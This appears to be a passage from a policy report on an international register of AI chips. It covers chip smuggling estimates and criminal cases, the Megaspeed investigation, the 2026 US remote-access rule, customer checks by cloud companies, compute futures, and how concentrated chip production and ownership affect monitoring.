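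Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the chips in the first count. Nobody has established that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% is, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A seller's chance of punishment is probably lower than the chance of discovery, because a newspaper investigation may never lead to charges, and reselling the chips inside China is legal.

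Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on press reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a country. Linked chip registers would allow a similar comparison for each chip.

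Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. A register that missed 3% of computing power would still be good enough to charge a fee on compute, but not to enforce the training ban in the 2025 draft treaty.

### Three criminal cases

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China, as Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February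 2026.

The US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). A register would have listed Hao Global as the chips' owner, so its entry for who ultimately controlled them would have been false or missing.

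Any register entry placing the chips at Hao Global's address would also have been false, and easy to disprove. The company operated from a vacant office suite, and the roughly 1,800 chips that reached China would need about two megawatts to run. The registry could have asked for an electricity contract before accepting the entry.

The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, according to Epoch AI. One of the men, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive, according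 to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

This case is the most troubling for a register because an inspector who saw the dummy servers but didn't check the chips inside might have confirmed false site entries.

The third case so far consists of allegations. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment describes an order for 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, with a packing list that gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los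 Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

If the allegations are true, a register based on the shipping papers would have listed all 27 servers as being in Malaysia. Under OHGOOD's procedure, a missing confirmation from the buyer would have exposed the problem within about a week, unless a shell company had sent a false confirmation.

### Megaspeed

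Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that became an official Nvidia partner in 2023. It bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly received more than 200 shipments in the first year of that period.

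The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore police inspected the company. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). When the two departments published this timeline in November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

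Megaspeed may have kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says it did, and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

The main evidence that chips might be missing is a difference between two counts. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI put Megaspeed's imports at 136,000 chips or more by November 2025, but Nvidia had found the equivalent of only 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so the difference does not prove that they went to China.

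Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry, Nvidia and others had inspected it and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The ministry replied in November 2026 that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits were routine, CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports.

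By then Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive had become a political scandal, and the Treasury secretary had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting the company, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods under US export controls, and BIS will normally refuse it.

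The US said it blacklisted the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This is not a finding that they had done so. The list includes Speedmatrix and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba that had financed Megaspeed. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

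On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry had no evidence against Speedmatrix and had not opened an investigation. Three days later, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. Police had been investigating Malaysia's possible use as a transit hub since April 2025, the home minister said in Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, but he would not say what they had found. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. After the blacklisting, Malaysia promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

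Malaysia could not easily check because companies could import AI chips without a permit and had needed one to re-export them only since July 2025. With a register of serial numbers and sites, inspectors could have asked Megaspeed to present the particular 50,000 chips that Nvidia had not seen. If those chips had left the country, their site entries would have been false. If they were still there but a Chinese company had directed the purchases, the entry for the ultimate controller would have been false. If Chinese customers were only renting the chips, both entries could have been correct, and only the users' names would have been missing. Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a full inventory.

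### Quick resale and amnesties

An honest owner may be tempted to sell outside the register if official sales take too long. At the rate of improvement used earlier, a $25,000 chip loses about $1,600 over 90 days but only about $125 over seven days. Quick registration would remove this small, avoidable reason to bypass the register. It would not stop an owner from selling to a buyer who could never get approval and offers $15,000 extra.

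CNAS thinks BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, without the drastic expansion of US rules that Convergence Analysis expected to be necessary.

An amnesty would give owners a limited time to declare unregistered chips without punishment. The closest evidence comes from companies that report their own export violations. Bosch did so and paid half the value of its illegal shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its own. The cases differ in other ways, so self-reporting may not explain the whole difference in penalties.

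An amnesty risks encouraging owners to leave chips undeclared until the next one. The government should therefore limit the amnesty to chips bought before it was announced, and raise the penalty for undeclared chips once it ends.

An agreement between the United States and China would need a broader amnesty. If a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, Chinese owners would hesitate to declare serial numbers that American prosecutors could use to trace their suppliers. The United States might have to promise not to use the register for this purpose, which would let some smugglers escape punishment.

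### Seller liability and rewards for informants

A shell company can disappear before anyone fines it, but the distributor that sold it the chips usually has assets and a business to protect. Suppose a distributor earns $1,250 on each $25,000 chip and must pay $50,000 for every chip that later goes missing. It will lose money, on average, on any customer with more than a 2.5% chance of diverting the chips. Such a distributor would be very unlikely to sell $160 million worth of chips to a company in a vacant office.

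A seller facing liability might refuse honest start-ups because they have no track record. One solution is to make sellers liable only if they skip specified checks, such as visiting the data centre and identifying who is paying. CNAS recommends that chip companies strengthen their checks, require the same of their distributors and report to BIS what they have done. Liability should extend to indirect sales, since otherwise a manufacturer could leave risky customers to its resellers.

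Informants can raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. CNAS proposes rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalty. In the Lui case, a fine of twice the value of the 27-server order would be about $15 million, and the reward would be between $1.5 million and $4.6 million. CNAS would also let private individuals sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

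Suppose five people know about an illegal sale and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. If every report leads to punishment, the loss needed to deter a sale with a $15,000 gap falls from $300,000 to about $66,000 per chip. But an informant promised a percentage of the fine gets nothing if the smuggler can't pay it. The government could instead pay rewards from a fund financed by fines on larger companies.

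### Do tighter limits enlarge the trade?

A tighter limit makes chips scarcer and so widens the price gap. In the earlier example of two firms trading compute permits, issuing 100 permits led to a price of 30 each. Now suppose the firms can also get compute off the register, at an extra cost of 35 per unit in handling and expected penalties:

| Permits issued | Off-register units | Total use | Permit price |
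|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 35 |
| 80 | 10 | 90 | 35 |
| 40 | 50 | 90 | 35 |

Cutting permits from 100 to 90 reduces total use to 90. If the government cuts further, the firms replace every missing permit with a unit bought off the register, so total use stays at 90 and the government can track less of it. To push total use below 90, it would have to raise the cost of off-register trade by catching more sellers or punishing them more severely. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it assumes that smugglers can supply any quantity at the same cost.

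The history of US controls partly fits this pattern. There is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, but large operations were under way by early 2024, as Allen reported in *Written Testimony* to a House committee. Tighter rules were probably not the only cause, since demand for AI chips was also growing rapidly everywhere.

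In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over roughly the next three months. Before the licence requirement, China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s in little more than a year, or about $3.6 billion every three months. By this rough comparison, smuggling replaced less than a third of the lost H20 sales by value.

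The limits can also tighten without any change in the rules. CNAS (2023) pointed out that if the performance threshold stays fixed while chips improve, a growing share of the world's chips will exceed it, giving smugglers more to divert. Enforcement has not kept pace. According to CNAS's 2025 report, smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

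Looser export limits should reduce smuggling, but only if legal chips arrive, because a buyer whose approved order never arrives still has a reason to pay a smuggler. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records described by Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped.

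## Renting compute without moving a chip

A company that can't buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Suppose a leasing firm owns 800 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and the register correctly lists the owner and the site. A cloud company runs the machines and leases all of them to a reseller for three years. The reseller rents 400 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, and the subsidiary trains a model on them for a customer in Shanghai. The register is still correct and an inspector would find all 800 chips in place, but the leasing firm no longer has any say in what they are used for.

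| Party | In the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Leasing firm | Who may buy the chips |
| Operator | Cloud company | Whether the machines have power and a network connection |
| Reseller | Holder of the three-year lease | Who gets the computing time |
| Tenant | Singapore company | What the chips calculate |
| Final user | Customer in Shanghai | What happens to the finished model |

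One company can have several of these roles. For example, Amazon owns and operates its Indiana cluster, and Anthropic is the tenant. The final user is the hardest to identify because it may never log in to the machines.

### Reservations, hourly rental and brokers

A customer that rents on demand pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but the provider can take the chips back when it needs them. A customer with a reservation commits to a fixed number of chips for months or years. Most compute is rented through private deals for large reservations, according to Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes rental prices. The keeper of a register would find a few large contracts much easier to record than millions of hourly rentals.

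Outsiders know little about these deals. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, describes a fragmented market with opaque prices. The request cites the economist Federico Bandi's estimate that the compute installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The rental market is probably smaller, since that estimate appears to include chips that owners use themselves.

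Brokers help smaller customers find capacity. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn, a start-up seeking a valuation of around $1 billion, connects data centres with companies that want short contracts. A broker that only introduces the two sides doesn't complicate a register much. If it rents the chips itself and sublets them, it becomes a reseller, and the authorities have another contract to trace.

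Other companies publish price indices. Silicon Data combines data from about 100 sources into an hourly rental index and does not broker deals. Compute Desk publishes a daily index for each chip model. Its announcement says the indices are built from verified private transactions, but *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) says they also use the published prices of specialist AI cloud companies. A cloud company can change a published price without renting out a single chip, so an index that relies on such prices is easier to manipulate.

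### Futures that pay cash

These indices are the basis for compute futures, which let a company fix a rental price in advance. Suppose a company needs 100 H100s for a month next summer, or 73,000 chip-hours, and the futures price is $2.50 an hour (an invented figure). It buys 100 contracts, each representing a month's rent for one chip. If the index rises to $3, the contracts pay the company 50 cents per chip-hour, or $36,500. Its rental bill is $219,000, so its net cost is the $182,500 it planned for. If the index falls to $2, the company loses $36,500 on the contracts and saves the same amount on rent.

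The company still has to find someone with 100 free H100s, and that supplier may charge more than the index. If the supplier charged $3.40 an hour, the company's net cost would be $211,700. The contracts settle in cash, so the buyer receives or pays the price difference and nobody provides any computing time. Under a physically settled contract, the seller would have to deliver the computing time.

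| Venue | Contract | Settlement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM MTF (Cyprus) | Rental indices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 | Cash | Trading since 3 December |
| Kalshi (US) | Nvidia chip rental prices | Cash | Already available |
| CME Group (US) | One month's rent for an H100 or B200 | Cash | Under CFTC review until 8 January 2027 |
| Intercontinental Exchange, ICE (US) | Compute price index | Cash | Planned, needs approval |
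| Architect (US) | Several makes and models of chip | Traders could swap contracts for real capacity | Planned, needs approval |

PM MTF admits only professional traders (*Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*, 2026). CME Group had planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October (CME Group, 2026), but Campbell reported that it would not have approval in time (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Both of CME's contracts would settle in cash (finanzen.at, *CME startet Compute-Futures*, 2026). CME has complained of a double standard because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offers a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). Another exchange, Nodal, is also seeking approval (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*,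 2026).

Architect's planned contracts come closest to transferring real compute. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026) describes an arrangement with Compute Desk for "exchange-for-physical" transactions, in which two traders replace a futures position with a private deal for real capacity. A register would need to record the private deal but could ignore cash-settled futures, because a Chinese company that bought them would receive only money.

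The CFTC doubts that compute is uniform enough for a futures market, because prices vary greatly between providers, regions and types of contract. It is also concerned that companies supplying the capacity can influence the index. Suppose an index averages the published prices of five cloud companies, and one raises its price by 50 cents an hour. The index rises by 10 cents. If that company holds futures on 10,000 chips for a month, it gains $730,000, even if no customer pays the higher price.

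The CFTC has asked whether it should allow contracts based on deals it can't inspect, and has received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). A confidential register of large leases could help if it included prices, which a register meant only to show who controls compute wouldn't need.

### The US remote-access rule

When the United States restricted chip sales to China, demand grew in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention rental, so it appeared that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad.

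The US response is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are 22 such countries, including China, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. The rule covers the Singapore tenant in the opening example because its parent is Chinese.

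The parent test predates this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates it to November 2023. Exporters still had to apply the test even though BIS chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

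Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to look closely. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and the training of models for a covered company. A cloud provider could therefore need a licence if a European customer trained a model for a Chinese client on 1,000 rented H100s.

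Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that taking on covered customers later could require one, according to National Law Review.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already above the threshold risk losing access to American chips if they continue without a licence after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day transition ends. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

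One exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. According to WilmerHale, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must have no other purpose. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s to rank its products, but would lose the exception if it also used them to write product descriptions. Both jobs can run on the same chips, so the operator would need to know what software its tenant was running.

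The rule also requires licences for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, except for deals between preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight. A separate requirement covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies if their suppliers report monthly. The remote-access control has no such exemption. An American cloud company can therefore receive 10,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company.

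### What 12 million TPP means in practice

A customer can rent up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. The limit is lower for newer, faster chips. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold.

BIS adds up the compute at separate sites only if they are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The table shows how this affects a Chinese company that wants about 800 H100s:

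| Arrangement | TPP counted together | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 at one site | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 378 at each of two linked sites | 12.0 million (just under) | No |
| 400 at each of two separate sites | 6.3 million at each | No |

In the last case, the company still gets 800 chips. If it later trains a single model across both sites, it may turn them into linked data centres without either operator knowing. The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests sites that operators run together, but the published definition is unclear on whether sites connected only by a customer would count.

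It is also unclear whether to count customers together or separately. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which would put this site above the threshold at 12.7 million TPP. But National Law Review refers to access for "a company", which suggests counting each company separately, at 6.3 million TPP. An operator with many small Chinese customers needs to know which reading is right to decide whether to apply for a licence.

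The threshold is based on the chips' computing power, regardless of how long a customer uses them. Renting 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, but renting 700 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental provides 319 times as many chip-hours. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 26 years to perform the amount of compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The rule therefore covers much smaller operations than training a leading model. This is partly deliberate, because BIS also wants to limit the compute available for running advanced models.

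### The dispute over legal authority

BIS claims that some rentals already required a licence. According to WilmerHale, the agency interprets an older rule as covering chips exported for a covered company that is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its compute. The two tests give different results:

| H100s at the data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | More than half? | Above 12 million TPP? |
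|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | No | Yes |

BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. National Law Review points out that this will surprise many operators, because they thought they had found a legal way to serve Chinese customers.

BIS has a reasonable argument for regulating the chips. They left the United States under rules that restrict their end use, and BIS can treat a forbidden change of use as a new transfer even if the chips stay in the same rack. The argument is strongest when the exporter knew from the start that a Chinese company would rent the chips.

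The argument is weaker for a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully and later signed a Chinese tenant, because the operator is only selling a service. BIS used to take that view, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to such services. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual origin as evidence of a split within the government. Even if a court limited the rule, BIS could refuse new chips to operators that rented to covered companies, which may matter more to them than a fine from a foreign government.

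### Identity checks by cloud companies

The rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), modeled on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Cloud companies would check anyone renting enough compute to develop a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the compute threshold as technology changed.

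Egan and Heim thought controlling access to cloud compute could be more precise than an export ban. A government can't easily recall a chip after a sale, but a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who train large AI models with potentially dangerous uses. The proposal relied partly on a 2023 executive order from President Biden that has since been revoked.

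Customer checks returned in 2026 as part of export controls. For licensed H200 sales to China, the Federal Register text requires "rigorous" screening of remote customers. Exporters making these sales must also list remote customers from eight places, including China, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to ArentFox Schiff. Under the November rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

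These checks are much narrower than the 2023 proposal because they are mainly for finding customers connected to particular countries. If an American or German company rented 100,000 H100s abroad to train a dangerous model for its own use, the November rule would not require its cloud provider to tell the government. The checks can help enforce export controls, but a government can't rely on them to learn who is training large models in general.

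Front companies can defeat these checks, just as they can defeat checks on chip buyers. But cloud companies have an advantage over chip sellers because they deal with the customer for as long as the rental lasts. They can investigate if payments start coming from an unknown company, or if a customer that claimed to need 50 chips for medical research asks for 5,000.

### Leases, quotas and contracts

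A register could include tenants in three ways. The least burdensome is to record large leases, with the names of the tenant and its parent company. The threshold should probably be in chip-hours so that companies can't avoid it with many short rentals. For example, the office could require a report when a tenant uses more than 72,000 H100-hours in 30 days, which equals 100 chips running for the whole period or 200 running for 15 days. Resellers would report their own customers in the same way, and the office would add up each tenant's rentals from different providers.

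Registering leases would reveal the company that rented 400 chips from each of two unconnected operators, but stopping the company would require another rule.

A stronger measure counts rented chips against the tenant's quota. Suppose a company has a quota of 1,000 H100s, owns 600 and rents 700 from a cloud company that owns 10,000. The tenant controls 1,300 and has to give up 300. The office must also subtract the 700 from the cloud company's account, leaving 9,300. Otherwise it would count 11,300 chips between the two companies when they own only 10,600.

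Short rentals complicate quotas because a company's peak number of chips can far exceed its yearly average. A company that rents 8,400 H100s for one month gets as many chip-hours as one that rents 700 for a year, about enough for 1.7×10^25 operations at 40% of rated speed. A quota based on the yearly average would treat the two alike, while one based on the peak would count twelve times as much against the first company. The average is fairer if the government cares about total computation, but the peak matters more if it wants time to react before a training run ends.

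The third approach puts the limits in the rental contract. The operator could cap the number of chips, forbid subletting without permission and reserve the right to inspect records and cut off service. Suppliers could require data centres that buy their chips to include these terms.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register large leases | Shows a tenant's rentals from several providers | Doesn't limit them |
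| Count against the tenant's quota | Stops a company renting what it may not own | Needs prompt, complete reports from all providers |
| Limit by contract | The operator can enforce it immediately | The operator may not want to lose the customer |

At $2.50 an hour, 758 H100s bring in about $16.6 million a year, so an operator has a financial incentive to accept a tenant's explanation. Contracts also can't stop a tenant from renting more chips elsewhere. It would make sense to require cut-off rights in contracts now and register large leases next. Quotas that include rented chips should wait until the office has reliable lease reports, because until then they would penalise tenants whose providers report honestly.

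### Secrecy, cost and customers who move

Cloud companies would object that their leases are commercial secrets. The CFTC believes that undisclosed private deals account for most of the market's value. Even if lease entries omitted prices, they could reveal an AI developer's plans to its rivals. Futures make such information more valuable, because an official who saw a reservation for 50,000 chips before anyone else could bet on higher rental prices. The office would therefore have to ban its staff from trading.

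The growth of price indices weakens the objection somewhat. Compute Desk says it receives verified private transactions, which suggests that some companies will share confidential deals if they trust the recipient and get something useful in return. A government could offer large operators the combined totals for their market in exchange for prompt reports.

Cost is a good argument against checking small customers. Suppose a proper ownership check costs $2,000. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the check costs about 0.01% of a year's rent for 758 H100s, but about four times the $480 that a student would pay for an eight-chip server for a day. Operators could give small customers a simple automated check and reserve the full investigation for those who approach the reporting threshold.

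Displacement is a more serious problem, because a Chinese company that wants 7,500 H100s could rent 750 from each of ten unconnected operators and keep every contract below the US threshold. Training one model across ten sites would be slower, but the company could easily run finished models at each site. A lease register would help only if the operators' governments shared their entries.

Customers could also move to operators that use Chinese chips, or even rent in the United States. The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that never left the country. If so, a provider serving a Chinese company could need a US licence for 800 H100s in Malaysia but not for 800 in Virginia. American authorities can more easily inspect or shut down a US data centre, which may justify some difference in treatment. But the tenant would get the same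 computing power, and without a domestic lease register the US government might not know about the lease.

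## How concentration and monitoring limit the register

One company in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and about a hundred sites house nearly half of it. An office could therefore register most chips by dealing with very few organisations. The remaining chips are much harder to find, and their number determines which rules the register can support.

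### A few manufacturers

Production has four bottlenecks, each with very few suppliers:

| Stage | Main suppliers | What an office could record |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Which factories have the machines |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Processors made |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an AI chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Memory sold to each packager |
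| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Finished chips and their identifiers |

Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chip manufacturing at about 90%. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it with memory about eight weeks before shipping. Packaging is a good time to create the register entry, because that is when the processor and memory become one product. TSMC also controls nearly all of the packaging that leading AI chips need, although Shavit worried in 2023 that packaging firms were scattered.

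This makes the register dependent on a few governments. Taiwan matters most, but it is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join most treaties. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the United States and China would need a special arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's factories. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will reduce the dependence on Taiwan but require more governments to cooperate.

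A register based on TSMC's output would also miss the chips that Huawei makes through a separate supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed. One Huawei data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest AI site (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). An American register would include none of this capacity.

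Outsiders can only estimate how much AI compute China has. Epoch AI calculates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that the US government monitor cloud companies more closely because the estimates vary so much. A register that covered Huawei's factories would need China's agreement.

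### Five owners with 71% of the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, or five million H100-equivalents. Reports from these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's compute. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue (Epoch AI), so the office could check about half of those sales by value against these customers' records.

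Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The total could fit either unit, because by late 2025 manufacturers had shipped roughly 20 million physical AI chips, and the computing power sold also came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The two totals are similar by coincidence, since many chips are slower than an H100 and many are faster. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power. As a count of physical chips, 1.12 million would be too low, because China has bought large numbers of slow ones.

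When only a few companies report, each one's mistakes are more serious. If Google understated its holdings by 1%, the register would miss 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than many companies own. The five companies would also have considerable influence over the rules and dominate any permit market.

Ownership reports would also leave out some of the most important users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. This method would list almost no chips under OpenAI, although the company had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Some data centres belong to joint ventures or to companies that investors set up for a single project. Epoch AI attributes the chips in these data centres informally, but a government would need a legal definition of the owner.

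### About a hundred large sites

Epoch AI has identified 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for their computers alone. The five with the most compute are:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computers (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
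| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Together, the 99 sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. This is roughly a tenth of the world's compute, if the total has grown about 2.6-fold in the past year. Ten teams of inspectors, each spending a week at a site, could visit them all in ten weeks.

Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure from a few months earlier was 15%. Much of the rise probably comes from better searching. A government could go further by requiring the five largest owners to list the addresses of their sites.

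The remaining sites will be harder to find because they are smaller. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Concentrating chips at a few sites also leaves their owners more vulnerable, because an enemy or saboteur would need to attack fewer targets.

### What monitoring has to achieve

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory published a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems for the authorities: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the agreement, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

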